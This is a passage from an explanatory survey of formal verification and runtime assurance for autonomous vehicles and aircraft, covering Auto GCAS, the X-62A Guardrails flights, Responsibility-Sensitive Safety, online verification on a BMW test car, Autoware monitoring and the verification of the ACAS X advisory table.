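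Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment on the aircraft. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V without Auto GCAS crashed into the sea. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the missing system, because it would not have worked if the mission computer had failed. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so engineers had to develop a hybrid flight computer before they could install Auto GCAS. In July 2026 the United States released new flight-control software for testing on these aircraft, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Israel has also ordered Auto GCAS for its F-16s.

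### When two prohibitions conflict

Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a hill while another aircraft passes just above it. It has to climb to avoid the hill but stay low to avoid the other aircraft. Each prohibition has its own recoverable set, and the aircraft may be in both sets even though no manoeuvre satisfies both prohibitions.

A monitor that only halts a program avoids this conflict, but an aircraft needs a fallback that satisfies all the prohibitions at once. The recoverable set for all of them together may be smaller than the overlap of the recoverable sets for each one alone. If it is, the switch has to act earlier.

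Hobbs and colleagues describe two designs. The first combines the monitors into one system that looks for a manoeuvre obeying every prohibition. For example, it would reject a manoeuvre that avoids traffic but leads into the ground. This design finds better solutions, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Air Combat Command says the US Air Force plans to combine its ground and air collision-avoidance systems in this way.

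The second design keeps the monitors separate and deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. Engineers can verify and replace each monitor individually, but the part that chooses between them becomes harder to verify. The aircraft may also have to break one prohibition to obey another, for example by crossing a geofence to avoid hitting the ground.

### Flights of the X-62A

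The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 used to test autonomous flight software, including pilots trained by machine learning. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test that could use the X-62A. A neural network would fly the aircraft to rejoin another in formation, while a runtime assurance system prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside a geofence. A human safety pilot could take over at any time. Engineers would also test the assurance system with a scripted controller in place of the network, so that they could trigger it predictably.

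*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a similar combination in simulation. A network trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and the assurance system supplied an evasive manoeuvre.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes real flights with a human pilot instead. The system, Guardrails, accepts commands from either a person or a learned controller. It blends the pilot's commands with those for a fallback maneuver, a level U-turn, and gives the fallback more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 tests during five flights in September 2024, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

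The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded the 4g limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails never commanded more than 4g, but the real aircraft overshot the commanded force, which the aircraft in its model does not do. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although strictly the aircraft broke the prohibition. They suggest a larger margin or a better model.

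Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. Giving the fallback more control would reduce the bobbing, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

These flights are good evidence that a simplified model can be accurate enough to protect a real fighter from a hostile pilot. They do not show how the system would handle a learned controller, which might issue commands no human pilot would think of. The proof covers those commands too, but only while the aircraft behaves as the model predicts.

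### The ASTM F3269 standard

F3269, from the standards body ASTM International, was the first standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. It covers aircraft with complex functions that engineers cannot verify to the usual level. According to Hobbs and colleagues, developers must instead provide strong evidence for the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The architecture allows several fallbacks, and a second version of the standard, from 2021, made it possible to use filters that adjust commands instead of switching controllers.

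This lets engineers retrain or replace the main controller without repeating the safety verification. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. A poor one would keep triggering the fallback, and the aircraft would get little done.

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports tests of a ground-avoidance system for light aircraft that uses NASA software designed with F3269 in mind. In 53 flights, the system avoided the terrain in reconstructions of real accidents and rarely intervened needlessly. The tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software. Autopilots on light aircraft generally pull less than 2g, so these aircraft need more room to recover than an F-16, but LeClair and colleagues found that having several escape paths to choose from helps.

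They also distinguish nuisance recoveries, which begin too early but need no response from the pilot, from recoveries that create a risk of collision where there was none, which are safety failures. The developer has to show that such failures are sufficiently unlikely.

### Guards that depend on learned perception

Auto GCAS can use a stored map because hills do not move. A system that prevents collisions with cars or pedestrians has to detect them. This usually requires machine learning, so the system depends on the same kind of unverified software that it is supposed to guard against.

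In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) propose a chain of guards. The first guard may use machine learning to perceive its surroundings. A simpler guard, or one that works differently, checks the first, and the chain ends with conventional components that engineers can fully verify. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the operating conditions into small categories, so that engineers need to trust each perception system only in limited circumstances.

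They prefer this to relying on the learned components, because engineers do not understand those components well enough to rule out rare failures. Testing cannot show that failures are rare enough when the requirement is less than one in a billion uses. They accept that a guard for a self-driving car is difficult to build without machine learning, so developers will also have to make the learned components as reliable as they can.

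A chain of guards helps only if the guards do not all fail together. Two cameras with different software may both miss a pedestrian in fog. A radar system that brakes for any solid object might catch that failure, but it would also brake for harmless objects, and a driver who can turn it off may do so.

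## An automated car that must not cause a collision

Unlike hills, other vehicles move. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, and it cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. As with the ground robot, no controller can rule out every collision.

Engineers cannot assume the worst about other road users. If every other driver were trying to hit the car, it would have a collision every few seconds in dense traffic, according to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022). Researchers therefore prove the weaker claim that the car never *causes* a collision as long as other road users keep within stated limits. Much depends on what those limits are and who chooses them.

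### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were looking for an alternative to counting test miles. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and the researchers expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Showing such a rate by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. The researchers also doubt that a simulator can replace the miles. A new version of the software might confuse human drivers by behaving oddly, and a simulator that was accurate for the old version may not reproduce their confusion.

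RSS instead turns the legal duty of care, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, into mathematics. It formalises five rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't insist on having priority if another driver fails to yield.
4. Drive more cautiously where something could be hidden from view.
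5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

RSS defines when a situation is dangerous and the "proper response" each driver must then make. There is no collision if everyone responds properly, and if one does occur, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible.

### The following distance

One car follows another along a single lane. The car ahead may brake suddenly, and the one behind takes a moment to react. RSS uses these quantities:

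- v is the speed of the rear car, and v_f is the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest the car ahead is assumed to brake.

The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, as in the ground robot's braking calculation. The last term is the distance the car ahead covers while it stops, which gives the rear car extra room.

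Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

- During its response time, the rear car travels 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s.
- It then needs 31²/8 = 120.1 m to stop.
- The car ahead stops in 30²/16 = 56.25 m.

The safe distance is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 = 79.1 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which responds properly never hits the one ahead. Two cars have to come closer than the safe distance before they can touch. When the gap shrinks to that distance, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b_min or harder. The safe distance is defined so that both cars can then stop without touching. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and a stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe. The same argument applies the next time the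 gap shrinks to the safe distance.

With several cars nearby, the RSS car calculates the proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This avoids the conflict between prohibitions that troubled the designers of aircraft monitors, but only because of how RSS defines the responses. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

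The original proof was on paper. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for the ground robot, and proved that cars following each other along a lane do not collide. Its method also translates the verified model into Python code for which the proof still holds, so engineers can test the code in a simulator.

### How each assumption changes the distance

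| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1 m |
| Rear car doesn't accelerate while responding | 71.3 m |
| Rear car takes 1 s to respond | 102.8 m |
| Rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s² | 39.1 m |
| Car ahead might brake at 10 m/s² | 90.4 m |
| Car ahead might stop instantly | 135.4 m |
| Wet road halves both braking figures | 143.0 m |

The rear car's own brakes greatly affect the distance it must keep, and its manufacturer can test them. They also affect how many cars a road can carry. If every car were 5 m long and kept the distance in the example, about 1,280 cars an hour would pass along a lane. With braking at 6 m/s², about 2,450 would.

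The manufacturer cannot test the brakes of whatever car is in front. Suppose the rear car keeps 79.1 m away and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car at about 9.5 m/s. It would avoid the collision by braking at 4.5 m/s², which many cars could do, but the proof no longer rules out a collision.

In a more extreme case, the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that RSS doesn't cover this. To cover it, an automated car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, which they consider too cautious for normal traffic. They describe choosing b_max as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the value because it determines what drivers may assume about each other.

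### Koopman's criticism and IEEE 2846

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, object that these parameters are not constants. Braking depends on tyres, slope, bends and the road surface, and any of these can change during a stop. If the car ahead brakes on dry road while the car behind meets ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², the safe distance in the example rises to about 440 m. Always keeping that distance would make a car useless on a motorway, but without it the guarantee would not hold when the car met such ice.

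They also extended the formula to cover collisions partway through braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume in their proof that the car ahead can brake harder than the one behind. Suppose instead that a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a loaded lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s², both travelling at 30 m/s. The original formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car needs less room to stop than the lorry. But the lorry begins to slow down first, and the car would hit it within two seconds unless the gap were at least 2.9 m.

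This second problem can be solved mathematically, but the first cannot, because somebody has to decide how much ice to allow for. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, addresses part of that decision by listing the kinds of assumption about other road users that a developer's safety model has to consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. It does not set values for these assumptions, so two developers can follow the standard and still build cars that keep very different distances.

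### Driving only while there is a way out

Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich instead developed software that calculates, many times a minute, everywhere other road users could legally go in the next few seconds. The software lets the car proceed only if the car has a manoeuvre that avoids all those places.

The calculation starts from a reachable set, which contains every state something could be in after a given time. Suppose another car is 20 m ahead, moving at 10 m/s, and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². After one second it is between 27.5 and 32.5 m from where the automated car is now. After three seconds it could have stopped at 30 m or reached 72.5 m. If the driver obeys a 15 m/s speed limit, the far end of the range falls to 62.5 m. Excluding illegal behaviour in this way is called set-based prediction.

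Deleting only the forbidden places from the reachable set leaves other places that a law-abiding driver could not reach. For example, a car may be allowed to stand beyond a traffic light but be unable to get there in time without running a red light. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) presents a method that keeps track of whole behaviours instead. The resulting set is smaller but still contains every legal behaviour, so the automated car has a better chance of finding a safe route.

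Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe what happens in each planning cycle:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable route, based on what other people will most likely do.
2. The software predicts everything they could legally do.
3. It finds the last point on the route from which the car could still brake or swerve to safety.
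4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still where stopping is allowed.
5. If it succeeds, the car may follow the proposed route up to that point. Otherwise, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous cycle.

The previous manoeuvre is still valid because the software planned it against every legal movement the others could make, including those they have made since. If the car starts with a safe manoeuvre, it therefore always has one, by the same reasoning as for the fighter's recoverable set. The planner in step 1 can be any program, including a neural network. *SanDRA* (2025) applies this kind of check to a language model that chooses driving manoeuvres.

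The fail-safe manoeuvre should not be too gentle. A car at 12 m/s takes three seconds to stop when braking at 4 m/s², and six seconds at 2 m/s². The software has to predict other people's movements until the car has stopped, and their reachable sets grow quickly, so a gentler manoeuvre is more likely to fail the check. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) reports using 4 m/s² as a compromise.

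### How this differs from RSS

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) guarantee what they call legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that RSS and Althoff's method both disregard behaviour that would make somebody else solely responsible for an accident.

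Pek and Althoff argue that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that other people follow common-sense rules. They also argue that it lacks a formal specification against which to check a planned route. The second criticism is reasonable, although *Slow Down, Move Over* has since supplied a formal model for driving along a lane. The first also applies to Pek and Althoff's own method, which assumes that other people obey the law. The method can stop relying on a rule when predicting what others will do, but only after it detects that someone has begun to break that rule.

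Set-based prediction also has parameters that somebody must choose. In the driving experiments, it capped pedestrians' speed at 2 m/s, which a running person would exceed. Its practical advantage is that it uses the actual layout of the road and can find a way to swerve as well as brake.

### Tests with a BMW

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series and describe three in detail.

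In the first test, they put a foam car in the lane and replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s, and the planner did not react to the foam car. The fail-safe manoeuvre then took over and stopped the BMW directly in front of it.

In the second experiment, a simulated car 45 m away in the next lane cut in and braked hard. The BMW, travelling at 12.6 m/s, swerved onto the hard shoulder. In the third, the sensors detected a foam pedestrian beside the lane, and the software simulated the figure stepping out. The researchers timed this so that the BMW had to swerve into the next lane instead of braking. The checks took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three experiments.

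These tests show that the computer can plan such manoeuvres fast enough and that a real car can drive them. They provide little evidence about perception, because every other moving road user was simulated. They also don't show whether real people stay within the predicted limits.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) adds simulations of dangerous urban accident sites, some with planners designed to ignore all other traffic. The car carried out only verified manoeuvres in every scenario. Althoff's university, TUM (2020), reports that he also concluded from simulations of everyday traffic that the safety layer did not worsen the driving.

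A separate study tested how often the layer would intervene needlessly. In March 2019, a person drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route between Munich and Unterschleißheim. The researchers later ran the software on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as the proposed route. They reported the drive with the most interventions, in which the proposed route passed 6,056 of 6,157 checks, or 98.36%.

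Pek and Althoff examined the other 101 by hand. Their percentages imply that 47 interventions were justified and 54 were not:

| Cause | Checks |
|---|---|
| Justified: driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Justified: high uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Justified: pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| Needless: right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 |
| Needless: optimisation software failed to find a manoeuvre | 14 |
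| Needless: vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 |

The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by about 30%, which is encouraging for such a cautious method. However, more than half of the interventions were false alarms, and the driver had right of way on most of the route. A route with more difficult junctions could produce many more false alarms until the prediction includes right-of-way rules. The recordings also cannot show how people nearby would have reacted if the car had braked.

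### Turning traffic law into logic

The missing right-of-way rules show why researchers want to formalise traffic law. Every rule in the prediction excludes some behaviour by other people and gives the automated car more room, but also adds an assumption that somebody may break. For example, the car can hardly cross a junction on green unless it assumes that other drivers will stop at red, but if it always assumes this, a driver who doesn't stop can hit it.

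The automated car must also obey traffic law, which is often vague. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues identify the thresholds for compliance as a particular difficulty. A person can understand an instruction to keep a reasonable distance, but a monitoring system has to be given that distance as a number.

Rules can also conflict. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes ranking them, so that keeping clear of pedestrians takes priority over staying in lane. The car may then cross a lane marking to give a pedestrian room.

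*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) rewrites part of RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Under RSS, a car must avoid aggressive driving and may drive assertively, but the RSS equations do not express these ideas in a form that lets a computer derive their consequences. Other researchers have started from the traffic code. Ishii (2026) recounts in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* that Rizaldi and colleagues wrote rules for the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL and generated monitoring code from them.

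### Checking the Autoware controller

All these proofs assume the car follows its planned route. Ishii examined that assumption in Autoware, an open-source driving system used in research and on real roads. Autoware's controller receives a series of waypoints, each with a position and a speed, and calculates the steering and acceleration needed to reach them.

The controller's code is too complicated to prove correct directly in KeYmaera X, so Ishii adapted a simpler ground-robot model by Bohrer and colleagues, in which the controller may choose any steering and acceleration within limits. He proved that the modelled car stays within a set margin of an arc leading to the waypoint and that, if it reaches the waypoint, its speed is in the required range. He also proved that from any position within that margin with the waypoint still ahead, some choice of acceleration brings the car to the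 waypoint.

He then recorded Autoware driving 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in each of two simulators, and checked afterwards whether it had kept within the model's limits. The results below allow an error of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed:

| Result for each stretch of driving | Simple simulator | AWSIM, a more detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Kept within the limits and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
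| Kept within the limits but missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a limit but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a limit and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not start in a state the model covers | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The second row was zero at every tolerance that Ishii tried. This is an experimental result, because the proof shows only that the car *can* reach the waypoint, not that Autoware will drive it there. Ishii also left out stretches whose recordings ended before the car reached its target, so some failures may be missing.

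Monitoring also exposed a mismatch that a proof could not have found. Ishii had limited the controller's acceleration commands to 1 m/s² in either direction, but the logs sometimes showed values of up to 2.5 m/s². He allowed for up to 1.5 m/s² in the model, and the monitor flagged anything above that.

With a tolerance of 0.05 m, the share of stretches on which the car stayed within the limits and reached the waypoint fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. An engineer could use such measurements to decide how much room a route planner should leave around the car. The study does not show that the car avoids collisions. Ishii leaves that to future work, along with using the monitor to intervene during a drive.

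### Whether anyone can model an open road

Unlike the lift, which had five reachable states, a road has no complete list of states. In 1999, Levitt argued that robots in open environments would meet objects and events that nobody had modelled in advance, and that halting each time would be neither practical nor safe. He thought they would have to use decision theory to weigh the possible outcomes of each action.

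In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, Muehlhauser put this to Platzer, who answered that decision theory needs even more models. A robot that weighs outcomes needs one model of its prior beliefs, another of how each observation should change them, and another of the loss from each action. Platzer agreed that models have to include uncertainty. For some purposes they should give probabilities, and for others they should allow anything within certain bounds or even treat the surroundings as an opponent.

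Platzer's reply is a sound argument against using decision theory to avoid models. It also applies to neural networks, because he counts predictions learned from data as models. It doesn't show that anyone can write a model good enough for a public road. But a proof doesn't need a list of everything that might happen. RSS assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than b_max, whether it brakes for a deer or a fallen ladder. A bound like this covers many events that no engineer thought of, though it fails when an event exceeds the bound or the sensors miss something.

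Joseph Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, and David Harel, who invented statecharts, did much to create model-based methods. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2022), they raise a more serious challenge, arguing that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based techniques. A lift or a thermostat receives simple data and pursues a fixed goal, but an automated car has to interpret images, build a picture of its surroundings, choose among goals that may conflict, plan how to achieve them, and add to its knowledge when it meets something new. Engineers cannot analyse every risk in such a system when they design it.

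They do not think machine learning alone is the solution, because nobody can explain the decisions of a car that one neural network controls from camera to steering wheel, and no rigorous method exists for validating such a system. They propose a hybrid design in which neural networks interpret the sensor data, the car uses the results to build an explicit model of its surroundings, and model-based software chooses goals and plans actions. Monitoring during operation would replace some of the analysis that engineers now do in advance. They see simulation and testing as the only realistic way to validate the whole system.

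That last claim conflicts with the argument by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car's decisions. Neither side has a complete answer. RSS depends on perception, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to test on about 100,000 hours of recorded data. They would use at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. As with a chain of guards, this approach works only if the systems rarely fail together. Sifakis and Harel acknowledge that testing whole autonomous systems would need far more powerful methods than engineers now have.

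The BMW's design already resembles the hybrid. A planner of any kind generates a route, and the car follows it only if the route passes a check in a model-based layer. The proof covers that layer, so engineers can focus testing on whether the car correctly detects its surroundings and whether other people behave in ways the model allows.

### What regulators require

ISO 26262, the main standard for safety in car electronics, deals with faults in hardware and software. A car without such faults can still pull out in front of a lorry, so driving decisions need separate rules.

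UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. It comes closest to what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for, because it gives numbers. At 60 km/h, it requires a gap of 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, while RSS with the parameters used above gives 30.2 m. The regulation also states which collisions the car must avoid when a slower vehicle cuts in. If the cutting-in vehicle holds its speed and has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 s, the car must avoid it whenever the time to collision exceeds

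v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. For a difference of 10 m/s, this is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The formula assumes that the automated car can brake at 6 m/s². More generally, the system must not cause any collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale. In 2021, the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

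None of these rules requires a mathematical proof. A manufacturer could include one in its evidence, but would still have to justify the limits it assumed on how other road users behave.

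## Collision-avoidance advice from tables and neural networks

People wrote the rules in the BMW's safety layer, so engineers can read them. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) takes its advice from a table of scores that a computer calculated, and researchers later trained neural networks to imitate such a table. Engineers can test the table or a network on any encounter, but they cannot learn how either will behave by reading it.

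The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large passenger aircraft carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and advise the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed when there is a risk of collision. The pilot still flies the aircraft. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

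ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers picture a zone shaped like a hockey puck around the aircraft that no other aircraft may enter. No system can prevent every near collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to separate them. The practical question is whether ACAS X ever gives advice that could lead to a near collision when different advice would have prevented it.

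### Calculating the table

The designers started with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Their model estimates how likely the two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. The designers assigned a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to disturbing the pilot. A computer then calculated which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

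It does this backwards in time, a method called dynamic programming. In an invented example, a near collision costs 1,000 points and an advisory costs 1:

- Just before the aircraft pass, they are at almost the same height. Silence carries a 10% chance of a near collision, so it costs 100 points on average. Advising a climb reduces the chance to 2% and costs 1 + 20 = 21 points, so the climb is better.
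- One step earlier, the aircraft have a 1% chance of drifting into that dangerous situation. Silence therefore costs 0.01 × 21 = 0.21 points. An immediate advisory costs at least 1 point, so silence is better.

The system therefore delays advice in some situations that could become dangerous, because there will probably be time to correct them later. This delay is deliberate, since pilots will not tolerate constant advice.

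The real table covers seven quantities: the distance between the aircraft, the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the size and direction of their relative horizontal speed, and the previous advisory. Together they make 648,591,384,375 combinations, each with a score for every possible advisory. Each score combines all the futures that were likely under the model into one number, with no reasons recorded, so an engineer looking at it cannot tell whether it is a sensible compromise or a mistake.

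Most real encounters also fall between the points in the table, where the aircraft's computer blends the scores of neighbouring points. The blend can favour an advisory that is best at none of them, as in this invented example, where higher scores are better:

| Position | Climb | Descend | No advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Second point | 0 | 10 | 6 |

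An engineer who checked both points would find advice to climb at one and to descend at the other, but halfway between them the pilot would get no advice.

### Where an advisory is safe

*Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) reports that a group of researchers became the independent verification and validation team for ACAS X in 2013. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers checked a table too large to verify directly. They used a simple model of two aircraft to prove where each advisory is safe, then compared the table's advice with the result.

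In the model, the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed. The equipped aircraft also keeps a straight course as seen from above, but the pilot can change its vertical speed. The system knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft. The pilot starts to follow an advisory within a set time and accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at no less than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

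Take two aircraft in level flight at the same height, approaching head-on at a combined 1,000 feet per second. ACAS X advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts at once:

- She reaches 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet.
- She climbs the next 61 feet in 2.4 seconds.
- After about 5.55 seconds, she is 100 feet above the intruder.

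The intruder must still be more than 500 feet away at that moment, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start more than about 6,050 feet apart.

A slow reaction greatly increases the safe distance. In the model, the pilot can accelerate the wrong way, at up to a third of gravity, until she responds. In three seconds she could lose 48 feet and be descending at 32 feet per second. She would need about 17 seconds in all to get 100 feet above the intruder, and the safe distance would grow to about 17,600 feet.

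In general, let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, h its height above the equipped aircraft, and r_v the closing speed. Let h_n(t) be the height the pilot has gained after t seconds if she complies as weakly as the rules permit. The puck has radius r_p and half-height h_p. A climb advisory is safe if, at every future time t,

|r − r_v·t| > r_p  or  h − h_n(t) < −h_p

The intruder is always either outside the puck's radius or below the puck. If the pilot climbs harder, the aircraft only gets further above the intruder.

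This formula is awkward to check billions of times because it mentions every future moment. The researchers therefore also worked out the boundary of the safe region piece by piece. For an intruder that the aircraft meets after reaching the advised vertical speed v_lo, the condition is

h < (v_lo/r_v)(r − r_p) − (v_lo − v)²/(2a_lo) − h_p

where v is the vertical speed at the start and a_lo the weakest permitted acceleration. With the numbers from the example, this again gives about 6,050 feet.

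Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used KeYmaera, the theorem prover from the ground robot's case, to prove that no near collision occurs in the model if every advisory satisfies the first formula. The proof allows the system to change its advice any number of times and the pilot to comply in any permitted way. A second proof showed that the two descriptions of the region are equivalent. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), they recall that they first tried the safety proof with the piecewise version and found it much harder.

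*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a way to derive the piecewise boundary automatically. Platzer's project description in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* argues that the effort is worthwhile for a system with worldwide impact. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) builds on the proof to show how engineers can replace one description of the region with the other without starting the safety proof again.

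The model's most restrictive assumption is that the intruder flies straight, since a real pilot may see the danger and turn or climb. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) instead treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions, including confused ones that increase the danger.

### How often the table disagreed

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first compared the safe regions with run 12, a development version of the table from July 2014. They examined 4,461,600 head-on situations and found 44,306, or 1.0%, in which the table's advice failed the safety condition. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were too close for any advisory to help, but in the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

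They then checked every point in the next version, run 13, apart from an advisory for encounters with several intruders, which the model did not cover. The later comparison allowed ACAS X to correct its first advisory:

| Comparison | Situations | Those with a provably better advisory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12, head-on, immediate reaction | 4.46 million | 32,782 | 0.7% |
| Run 13, reaction after 3 s | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion | 2.3% |
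| Run 13, allowing a later correction | 648.6 billion | 31.6 to 898.7 million | 0.005% to 0.14% |

The remaining 97.7% in the second comparison includes situations in which no advisory was provably safe, so it is not the share in which the table's advice was safe. None of these percentages is the chance of bad advice on a flight, because the designers placed points more densely where aircraft are close together, and a rare encounter takes up as much of the table as a common one.

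### What the disagreements meant

Some were real faults. In one encounter, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft cross altitudes and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the intruder passes 67 feet away vertically, a near collision caused by the advice.

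Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. The developers had independently found a similar case by simulation, but the proof let the researchers search the whole grid for such faults.

Many other disagreements were harmless. The first two comparisons assumed that the pilot would follow one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it if the danger grows. The developers objected that this assumption produced false alarms. Jeannin and colleagues then defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is already safe or a later advisory can still make it safe. They repeated the check for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on a 480-core cluster.

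The remaining failures are more serious because, once they occur, the system may have no safe correction. In one of them, the intruder is 300 feet above the equipped aircraft and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The equipped aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the table's advisory is to keep descending. The fastest descent ACAS X can advise is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder catches up from above. An initial advisory to climb would have avoided the near collision.

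A failed check does not prove that a crash would follow. The safety conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and the pilot in the model may behave worse than real pilots. The comparison also left out the additional scores that ACAS X calculates in flight to account for the ground and for other equipped aircraft. It covered the points in the table but not the spaces between them, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

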